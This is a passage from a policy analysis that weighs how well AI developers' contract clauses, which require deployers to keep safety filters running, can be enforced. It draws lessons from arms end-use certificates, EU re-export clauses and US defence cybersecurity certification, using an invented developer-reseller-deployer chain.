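The three-year figures may be too high, because an auditor who misses a problem once may miss it again for the same reason. An audit rate of 1% would not deter a start-up that has much less than $7.1 million to lose, unless the start-up overestimates its chance of being caught. A safety case that relied on these audits to find and correct missing filters could claim a reduction of less than 1% in the risk from missing filters.

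Ten random audits are also too few to estimate how many deployers comply. Even if every audit were perfect and all ten deployers passed, up to about 26% of deployers could lack the filter, at 95% confidence. With 100 clean audits, the limit would be about 3%. The precision depends mainly on the number of audits, so auditing 1% of deployers would be reasonable if Alder had 10,000 of them.

Alder could find more breaches by targeting suspicious deployers for audits. Suppose complaints and test requests point to 50 such deployers, of which 40 have no filter. Ten audits of these deployers would find about 5.6 missing filters instead of 0.7, though Alder would still need some random audits to estimate overall compliance. It would also have to stop its sales staff from removing large customers from the list.

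## End-use certificates and re-export clauses in export control

Governments that let companies sell weapons abroad also rely on promises from the buyers. These governments have more power than an AI developer has over its deployers, because they can forbid the sale and prosecute a dishonest seller. But officials visit only a small share of buyers, and some buyers refuse to show them the weapons.

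### How the promise works

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell 500 rifles to a foreign police force. The process typically has six steps, though not every country uses all of them.

1. The manufacturer asks its government for an export licence and states what it is selling and to whom.
2. The buyer signs an end-use certificate, a statement of who will use the goods and for what.
3. The buyer often also promises not to re-export the goods. Under droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 25 February 1998 on War Material* (1998), a translation of the Swiss rules, a foreign government undertakes not to export, sell, lend or give away the weapons it buys.
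4. Officials may carry out a pre-licence check to find out whether the buyer exists and the order is genuine.
5. After delivery, inspectors may carry out a post-shipment check, in which they visit the police force and count the rifles.
6. If rifles are missing, the government can refuse later licences, add the buyer to a watch list, or prosecute anyone within its reach who broke the law.

A flow-down clause would also require the buyer to make the next buyer accept the same promise. Switzerland moved closer to this after a Polish company apparently passed 645,000 rounds of Swiss sniper ammunition to Ukraine (Bluewin, *645,000 rounds of Swiss sniper ammunition reached Ukraine*, 2024). The company was allowed to resell it only within Poland, to buyers such as state authorities and security firms. According to The Swiss Times' *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company*, private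 dealers must now confirm in writing that they will resell small arms and ammunition only in their own country or to final recipients in named countries.

A government also has powers that a private supplier lacks. American export rules cover re-exports as well as exports, so a trader who never signed a certificate can still break the law by passing the goods on. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *Annual Report to Congress* records 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025. A developer that wants to stop a stranger from using a copied model may have only an uncertain copyright claim.

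Inspectors have weaker powers abroad, where they need the host country's cooperation. SECO, the Swiss licensing authority, therefore requires buyers of finished weapons to agree to later inspections as part of their promise.

### How many exports officials check

The US State Department checks commercial arms exports through a programme called Blue Lantern. Every export under its licences is subject to monitoring, but the department began only about 390 checks in fiscal year 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350 cases that year and rated 27% of them unfavourable. In 2019, the firm reported, more than 40% of closed cases revealed inconsistencies or information that officials could not verify.

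An unfavourable result does not necessarily mean that somebody diverted weapons. The most common reason in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate (55 cases). In another 20 cases, officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in five the buyer lacked secure storage. Some checks take place before the sale, so an unfavourable result may also mean that officials stopped a bad sale.

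Officials choose which cases to check, so the 27% is not a breach rate for all American arms exports either. They use a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag licence applications. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Obtains Data on Arms Export End-use Monitoring* describes the programme as looking into suspicious applications and reports of misuse.

Suppose a country approves 100,000 exports, of which 1,000 look suspicious, and 30% of the suspicious ones break the rules. If 1% of the other 99,000 also break them, the overall breach rate is 1.3%. If only 0.1% of the others do, it is 0.4%. An inspector who visits only suspicious buyers will find a 30% breach rate in both cases and cannot tell which overall rate is true.

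Small numbers make the regional figures unstable as well. The unfavourable share for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year, while the share for sub-Saharan Africa fell from 40% to 10%. Only about 16 of the checks begun in 2025 were in South and Central Asia, so a few cases could explain much of the increase there.

BIS completed 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. Its officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. According to a bill reproduced by congress.wiki, there were 11 such officers in 2025, often covering several countries each. If those 11 did all of the embassy and consulate checks, they averaged about 147 each, or nearly three a week.

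The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS chooses these checks. It covered 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 80% favourable and 6% unfavourable. It could not complete the remaining 14%, for example because the company did not cooperate or inspectors could not find it.

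Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know or use the bureau's main guidance on choosing high-risk shipments. One searched transactions up to 12 months old and another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment. The 6% is not a reliable breach rate even for high-risk shipments, because the specialists did not select them consistently.

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports, or about one in 14,600, for post-shipment checks. The total appears to include ordinary commercial goods, so the rate for sensitive goods was probably higher.

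Inspectors never carried out 23 of those 642 checks, and BIS managers did not know this until the auditors told them. In 13 other cases, specialists failed to add Chinese companies to a watch list after an unsatisfactory result. A developer that counts the audits it has ordered, without checking that staff finished them and acted on the results, could miss similar failures.

Random checks this rare would deter almost nobody, for the same reason as Alder's rare audits. Even if every check found the diversion, deterring a dealer who gains $100,000 from it would require an expected loss of about $1.5 billion if caught. If good intelligence raised the chance of a check to 5%, the required loss would fall to $2 million.

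### Weapons that Swiss inspectors could not find

Switzerland began on-site inspections after Swiss hand grenades turned up in the Syrian civil war in 2012. The Swiss Times' *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video* explains that the United Arab Emirates had bought the grenades and given them to Jordan.

SECO's summary of 2024 arms exports, *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025), counts 65 inspections in 40 countries since 2012. In 2024, SECO approved 1,914 export applications, rejected one, and sent inspectors to six countries.

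The inspections have found some clear failures. Inspectors could verify only nine of 40 guns that Lebanon had bought in 2016, according to Swissinfo. Nobody established whether Lebanon had passed on the other 31 or merely denied access to them. Switzerland stopped approving arms exports to the country, which reduced the risk from future sales but did not recover the unverified guns.

Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* reports that inspectors in Jordan could verify only slightly more than a third of the weapons. Jordan refused to show them some weapons, and there was "no trace" of others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. Bluewin's *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video* (2024) reports that Indian officials showed inspectors many of the weapons by video call and that SECO called the result unsatisfactory.

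On 29 November 2026, Swiss voters approved a law that no longer requires 36 partner countries to promise not to re-export Swiss weapons. The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules* reports 54.3% support. The partners are mostly Western countries that Switzerland considers to have similar export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026). Without the promise, Switzerland also loses the basis for inspecting the weapons.

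Supporters argued that the old rule was driving customers away from the Swiss arms industry, and that trusted partners can decide where weapons should go. But partners do not always choose as Switzerland would. Swissinfo reports that Swiss federal auditors had earlier pointed to tanks that reached Qatar through Canada and pistol parts that reached Saudi Arabia through the United States. The reform also removes the promise for many of the industry's most valuable customers, since about 80% of Swiss military exports go to other European countries. AI developers face similar pressure when a large customer objects to a use restriction.

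### Heckler & Koch's rifles in Mexico

The German gunmaker Heckler & Koch sold assault rifles to Mexico under licences that its staff obtained with false end-use certificates. The certificates left out several Mexican states that the German government apparently considered too risky, but the rifles went there anyway. The regional court in Stuttgart found that the licence for more than 4,200 rifles was based on certificates known to be false, according to Ökumenisches Büro, a campaign group in Munich.

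In 2019 the court gave two former employees suspended sentences of 17 and 22 months and acquitted three other people, according to DW's *Heckler & Koch to pay for illegal arms sales to Mexico* (2021). It also ordered the confiscation of about €3.7 million in revenue.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) largely upheld this judgment in *BGH 3 StR 474/19* (2021). It held that the certificates were not part of the export licences under the War Weapons Control Act, as ECCHR's *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021) explains. Delivering the rifles to a state not listed on the certificate therefore did not in itself breach the licence. The employees' offence was obtaining the licences by deceit.

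This distinction matters because deceit is harder to prove. If the licence had included the list of permitted states, prosecutors could have compared it with the places where the rifles ended up. Instead they had to show that somebody applied for the licence knowing the certificate was false. An honest exporter whose Mexican buyer later moved the rifles might have committed no offence. AI contracts raise a similar issue, because a developer that only asks a deployer to describe its intended use may have a weaker claim than one whose contract limits the deployer to that use.

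Confiscating the company's revenue is a tougher penalty than confiscating its profit, but it deters only if the chance of being caught is high enough. Suppose the rifles cost €3 million to make and sell, leaving a profit of €0.7 million. If caught, the company would lose the €3 million it had spent, so the deal would still be worthwhile on average if the chance of being caught were below 19%. Himmelheber (2024), in *Mexiko-Verfahren*, reports that the courts settled the last part of the confiscation only in March 2024, five years after the first judgment.

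### Components for Russian weapons and the EU's re-export clause

Investigators have repeatedly found Western electronics in Russian missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine. Many of these parts are ordinary chips that distributors sell in large quantities, often without an export licence or an end-use certificate. The chips may pass through several traders, and inspectors who visit the first buyer will usually find that it has already resold them.

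Enforcement against these traders is slow. During the period covered by its inspector general's audit, BIS opened 290 cases related to exports to Russia or Belarus and closed only seven. A case generally takes four to five years, according to the auditors, and a trader could set up a new company many times before it closes.

The European Union responded with Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014. Since March 2024, it has required EU exporters of certain goods to include a contract term that forbids buyers from re-exporting them to Russia or for use there. The goods include firearms, aviation parts and electronics that Russia needs for weapons. Sales to listed partner countries, including the United States and Japan, are exempt.

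The contract must also contain adequate remedies for a breach, such as a penalty or the right to end the contract. An exporter that learns of a breach must report it to its national authority. For example, a German company selling navigation chips to a distributor in Central Asia might set a penalty of half the contract price and, if the chips reach Russia, stop deliveries and tell the German authorities. The European Commission's model clause also requires the buyer to use its best efforts to stop resellers from defeating the ban, and to set up monitoring to detect any that do.

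The EU re-export clause closely resembles a flow-down clause in an AI contract, but EU exporters are legally required to include it, whereas an AI developer's choice to include one is usually just a business decision. The duty still falls mainly on the exporter. If the distributor is a shell company that closes after one shipment, nobody is left to pay the penalty.

Trade statistics can't easily show how well the clause works. If exports of chips to a suspected transit country fell after March 2024, stricter customs checks, wary banks or the threat of American sanctions might explain the fall. Smugglers might also have rerouted shipments through another country. A better test would trace components found in recently made weapons and compare the share sold under contracts with the clause to the share of all comparable sales made under such contracts.

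### AI chips and the Super Micro case

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One of the accused co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. These are allegations, and the three face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

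Prosecutors allege that a senior executive of the manufacturer evaded the control. In the Heckler & Koch case, too, the seller's employees falsified the destination. An end-use certificate is meant to stop an honest exporter from supplying a dishonest buyer, and it gives little protection when the two cooperate. An AI developer has less reason to help a misuser, but a reseller paid by volume might be tempted to do so.

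The case doesn't show how many chips reach China illegally. A conviction would establish a minimum, but the total could be much larger because smugglers try to avoid leaving records. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that the American government's July 2025 AI plan calls for stronger enforcement against the diversion of AI computing power.

BIS says its stronger enforcement has restored deterrence. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a single $95 million settlement with the software company Cadence made up 88% of the civil penalties in 2025. One large case is weak evidence that the average smuggler now runs a greater risk.

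### What made the promises more effective

Weapons are easier to control when inspectors can count them. Lebanon's end-use certificate covered 40 specific guns, so inspectors could report exactly how many they had failed to verify. Nobody could do this for thousands of cheap chips that a trader has already resold.

On-site checks seem to help when governments pay for enough of them. The Intercept (2025) reports that early Pentagon reviews criticised the tracking of sensitive American weapons in Ukraine. Compliance with the monitoring rules improved after the United States expanded monitoring and hired more staff. Ukraine had strong reasons to cooperate because it depended on further deliveries, so the same effort might achieve less elsewhere. Compliance also does not directly measure how many weapons were diverted.

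Checks achieve less if nobody acts on what they find. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign partners in February 2025. The report also found that the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had assessed whether most of the known incidents needed reporting.

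Making the exporter liable is practical because the government can usually reach the exporter even if it can't reach the buyer. SECO can inspect Swiss arms manufacturers at any time without asking a foreign government. The Swiss Federal Audit Office called these company audits a strong control but found that SECO gave them lower priority. Liability can also give exporters a reason to investigate their buyers.

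Refusing later licences works best against a buyer that needs more of the product, such as an army that wants spare parts and ammunition for the next 20 years. It works less well against a front company set up for one shipment.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison. Governments tend to impose stricter checks where they expect trouble, so simply comparing countries could even make inspections look harmful.

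### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Developers that host their own models already have some of these advantages, but most of them disappear when somebody downloads the weights.

| What helps in export control | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Items that inspectors can count | Accounts and requests, though one person may use several accounts | None, because anyone with the file can copy it |
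| On-site checks | The developer can examine activity on its own servers, but needs permission to inspect a deployer or a cloud company | The developer would have to know who has a copy and get permission to visit |
| Liability for the supplier | A contract can make the deployer pay, but the developer may face no penalty for failing to check | A licence can make the first recipient liable, but later recipients may be unknown |
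| Denial of later supply | The developer can suspend access at once | The developer can withhold only future versions |

Inspectors can find out whether a police force has given away any of its rifles by counting them, because any rifle it gave away will be missing. But a laboratory that gives away a copy of a model still has its own, so an inspector who finds the file on the right server doesn't know whether other copies exist.

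A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can cut off a deployer's access the same day. In this respect, hosting is more like renting out equipment than exporting it. Arms exporters have no such control over weapons they have already delivered. When Swiss inspectors failed to verify 31 guns sold to Lebanon, Switzerland could stop selling guns to the country but could not disable those 31.

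In the invented chain, Alder could use its control over supply as a government uses licences. It could ask Birch to name each new deployer and its intended use, check the riskiest deployers before granting access, and refuse the next model to any reseller that hid a customer. Alder could justify giving these steps more credit than Birch's signature alone if it could show from its records that staff completed the checks and acted on the results.

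A government could add legal force by requiring export licences for models. In January 2025 the United States adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of some of the most advanced closed models but exempted open-weight ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. An export licence could cover a developer that ships its weights to a foreign data centre, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can already download.

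## Cybersecurity clauses passed down the defence supply chain

The US Defense Department requires its contractors to copy a cybersecurity clause into many of their subcontracts, so the same duties can apply to a small workshop that has never dealt with the department. For years the department mostly took companies' word that they complied. Its auditors inspected some contractors' networks and found basic protections missing. The department then designed a programme of outside assessments, but suspended the main part in July 2026, about four months before it was due to start.

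### What the clause requires

The DFARS 252.204-7012 clause protects covered defence information, which is unclassified but sensitive. *Subpart 204.73* of the US Department of Defense's procurement rules lists engineering drawings, specifications and source code as examples of technical information. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2016), applies to unclassified computer systems that a contractor owns or that someone operates on its behalf.

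A contractor has four main duties.

- It must provide adequate security, which generally means meeting the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These cover matters such as who can use a system and how the company monitors it.
- It must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it.
- It must preserve affected media and monitoring data for at least 90 days and hand over any malicious software it isolates, as The Art of Service's *DFARS 252.204-7012* explains.
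- It must include the clause in any subcontract that will involve covered defence information or operationally critical support, according to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products do not need the clause.

Suppose a missile manufacturer sends a drawing to a machine shop, which sends it to a heat-treatment company. All three companies now have a copy, so a spy needs to break into only one of them. If each has adequate security with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%, the same as the chance that Alder's filter was missing at the end of its chain.

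A subcontractor reports an incident directly to the department and gives the report number to the company above it. Each company passes the number up until it reaches the prime contractor, which has the contract with the department. An AI developer would rarely get such a report from a firm two levels down. Contractors reported 248 incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, excluding any they did not detect.

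### How contractors score themselves

Since late 2020 the department has required many contractors to score themselves against the 110 requirements and post the result in its supplier database. Each company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on the requirement's importance, so the score can fall as low as −203.

A prime contractor cannot look up its subcontractors' scores in the database, so it has to ask for them. It also has no contract with its subcontractors' own suppliers. If it has 50 subcontractors and each uses ten suppliers, the next tier has up to 500 companies. A subcontractor may not want to name its suppliers, because the prime contractor could then buy from them directly.

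### What auditors found on contractors' networks

The Secretary of Defense asked for an independent check, which the DoD Office of Inspector General reported in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million but could evaluate only nine, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), an article from the defence trade association NDIA. MeriTalk reports weaknesses at ten contractors.

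*Uncontrolled Information* (2019), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists contractors' common failings in multifactor authentication, passwords, the handling of known vulnerabilities, and removable media such as USB sticks. The contractors had already agreed to take ordinary precautions in these areas.

Inside Defense reports that the military services and defence agencies had no processes to verify that contractors used the required controls. The inspector general suggested they could add audit rights to their contracts. Another audit by the inspector general's office found that contractors doing military research were also failing to protect this kind of information.

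Nine or ten companies are too few to estimate a compliance rate for the department's roughly 200,000 suppliers. The audit is also weak evidence about small firms further down the chain, because the auditors chose companies with contracts of at least $1 million. To compare tiers, the department would need to inspect about 60 randomly chosen companies in each, which would give each tier's compliance rate to within 13 percentage points.

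A count of companies with weaknesses can also make security look worse than it is. A company with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of the 110 requirements has only a 3.5% chance of meeting them all. It would probably fail a strict test but still be much harder to attack than a company that had ignored the clause. An AI safety case similarly needs to distinguish a deployer that made a small mistake in its filter settings from one that never installed the filter.

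The inspector could also compare its own score for each company with the one the company had posted. PreVeil, which sells compliance software and so has a commercial interest in the department's answer, told the department that inflated scores and legal settlements show that self-assessment does not work without real consequences. The settlements show how inflated a posted score can be, but not how common inflated scores are.

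### Paying for false statements

The False Claims Act allows the US government to recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, which gives employees a reason to report problems that a buyer cannot see from outside.

In March 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, would pay $4.6 million to settle a case about its cybersecurity. The company had given its own security a score of 104 in January 2021, but a consultant it had hired put the score at −142 in July 2022. The company did not correct the score in the Department of Defense's database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000.

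The consultant found the problem, but the department saw the old score for another 11 months. A developer that requires deployers to hire outside assessors should therefore have the assessors send it the results directly.

In September 2025, Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000. The government alleged that it had posted a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, and that the laboratory doing the defence work lacked required protections. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team brought the case.

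Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a larger settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which the government announced on 3 November. The government alleged that the companies claimed payment between January 2018 and October 2024 while knowing they did not meet the cybersecurity requirements. It also alleged that they lacked required security plans for much of that time, submitted inaccurate assessments, and stored defence information with a cloud provider without making sure the provider was secure enough. The companies did some of the work under subcontracts.

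The allegations against ILC did not include a cyberattack or data breach. A company can therefore face a penalty for a false statement about its security even if nobody steals anything. Enforcement is easier because the government does not have to wait for harm or trace a theft to a particular network. But the alleged conduct lasted nearly seven years, and the settlement came two years after it ended.

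AI developers cannot normally use this law against deployers, because deployers pay the developer rather than claim money from the government. Developers could, however, copy parts of the law into their contracts. Alder could require a named officer at Cedar to sign a specific statement, such as "the filter ran on all client traffic this quarter", and could make a false statement a breach even if no misuse followed. It could also reward Cedar's employees for reporting a missing filter.

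### The certification programme

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, after the inspector general's audit, and simplified it in 2024. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels based on how sensitive the information is.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The company, every year | Not required |
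| 2, self-assessed | Controlled information that is not defence-related | 110 | The company, every three years | Not required |
| 2, certified | Defence-related controlled information | 110 | An accredited private assessor, every three years | Suspended |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | 134 | A government assessment centre, every three years | Suspended |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. A company without the required status cannot win the contract or have it extended (Holland & Knight, *CMMC Goes Live*, 2025). This gives companies a stronger incentive to comply than a clause that matters only after a breach.

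The programme was to take effect over three years. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and introduced self-assessments into contracts. Phase 2 would have added private assessors on 10 November 2026.

In March 2026 GAO criticised the department for not planning what to do if there were too few assessors. By December 2025 the accreditation body, the Cyber AB, had authorised 92 assessment organisations, and another 28 were at earlier stages of approval. PreVeil estimates that about 80,000 companies face assessment. If that is right, each authorised organisation would have to carry out about 290 assessments a year, or more than one every working day, to assess every company once every three years. The phased start would have spread out the initial demand, but the department would still have needed many more assessors.

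Officials told GAO that the department could waive the assessments if problems arose. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying compliance. A developer that exempts deployers whenever assessors are busy would have the same problem.

### Why the department suspended outside assessment

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and set up a task force to review the programme. One of its memoranda called the burdens on contractors "significant and often prohibitive", according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). DefenseScoop reports that government research had suggested the requirements would drive many businesses out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses' compliance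 costs.

Small businesses make up about three quarters of the defence industry. Lyndon Lattie, the head of one five-person company, told a congressional hearing in November that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. That is almost $40,000 per employee. PreVeil puts the assessment alone at $30,000 to $50,000, so much of the cost comes from preparation and repairs. Some of it pays for security that the clause already required, so a company that had fully complied would have faced a smaller bill.

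Larger companies also objected. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) supported the suspension. Its members include businesses of all sizes and sold the government more than $170 billion of goods and services in 2025. The Cyber AB defended its network of private assessors as "the converse of bureaucracy", but also supported cutting unnecessary costs and duplicate paperwork.

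SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, over half of which supported the pause. The respondents chose to take part, so this is not a reliable measure of opinion among all contractors. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to focus less on assessments at a single point in time. Her concern is reasonable, since a company could pass an inspection and neglect its network for most of the next three years. But the pause leaves the department relying mainly on companies' own assessments, which have the same weakness and no outside check.

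The clause and its 110 requirements remain in force. The department says it will enforce them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* (2026). NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026) argues that enforcement now depends more on the accuracy of self-assessments.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The pause was still in place at the 18 November hearing.

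Prime contractors can still ask their subcontractors for certification. In a survey by Redspin, which provides CMMC assessments, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing their requirements, and 39.5% were undecided. Among subcontractors, 76.6% had heard nothing about the pause from their prime contractors, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). These percentages could come from a survey of as few as 43 prime contractors and 47 subcontractors, so the true figures could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

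The survey also found that 78.2% of respondents either had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards certification. This figure combines the two groups, so it is not a certification rate. GAO's report gives the number of assessors but not the number of certified contractors.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A defence department has several advantages that an AI developer lacks. It is the main customer for many of its suppliers and can make security a condition of winning a contract. It also specifies controls that an inspector can test. Contractors have their own reasons to keep intruders out, who might steal their designs as well as the department's. An AI deployer enforcing a weapons ban must instead judge what its paying customers are doing.

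The 2019 audit is therefore good evidence against assuming that deployers who sign a flow-down clause comply with it, but it does not provide a compliance rate to replace the 90% in Alder's calculation. Alder's condition might be much easier to meet, because leaving a supplied filter switched on costs less than securing a company network. Alder could also test the filter by sending requests to Cedar's app, whereas many of a contractor's protections are visible only from inside its network.

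The defence record is weaker evidence that outside assessment reduces harm. The department suspended the programme before certification became a general requirement, so there is no period of full operation to compare with the years of self-assessment.

Cost could be a greater obstacle for AI developers than for the department, which feared losing small suppliers even though many of them have few other customers for their military products. A three-person start-up facing a $40,000 assessment could switch to another developer's model, unless developers agreed on a common assessment or a government required one.

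Outside assessors may also struggle to keep up with changing rules. The certification programme still uses Revision 2 of the NIST standard, although NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024. The organisations responsible for training assessors told GAO they could need up to a year to update their courses and exams after new rules are final. AI developers sometimes revise their usage policies more often than that. An assessment programme would be easier to maintain if it tested a few stable conditions, such as whether a filter runs and whether staff respond to its alerts, instead of every item in a usage policy.

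The contractors at the November hearing suggested ways to reduce the number of firms that need expensive protection. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that officials are often inconsistent about which information they mark as sensitive, so companies secure whole packages of documents even when only a small part needs protection. Lattie said the department's task force had also concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. An AI developer could similarly concentrate on deployers whose products could give dangerous help. An app that can only track parcels may not need a biology assessment.

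Allison Giddens, co-owner of a manufacturing company in Georgia, explained why it is hard to send subcontractors less information. A heat-treatment company needs the engineering drawing to do its work, and removing the sensitive parts can remove essential manufacturing details. Other witnesses proposed secure online environments where suppliers could use sensitive documents without building their own systems to store them. The protection would then depend less on each supplier's network, just as Alder's filter would depend on fewer firms if Birch ran it on its own servers. Giddens said machine shops would still need some printed drawings.
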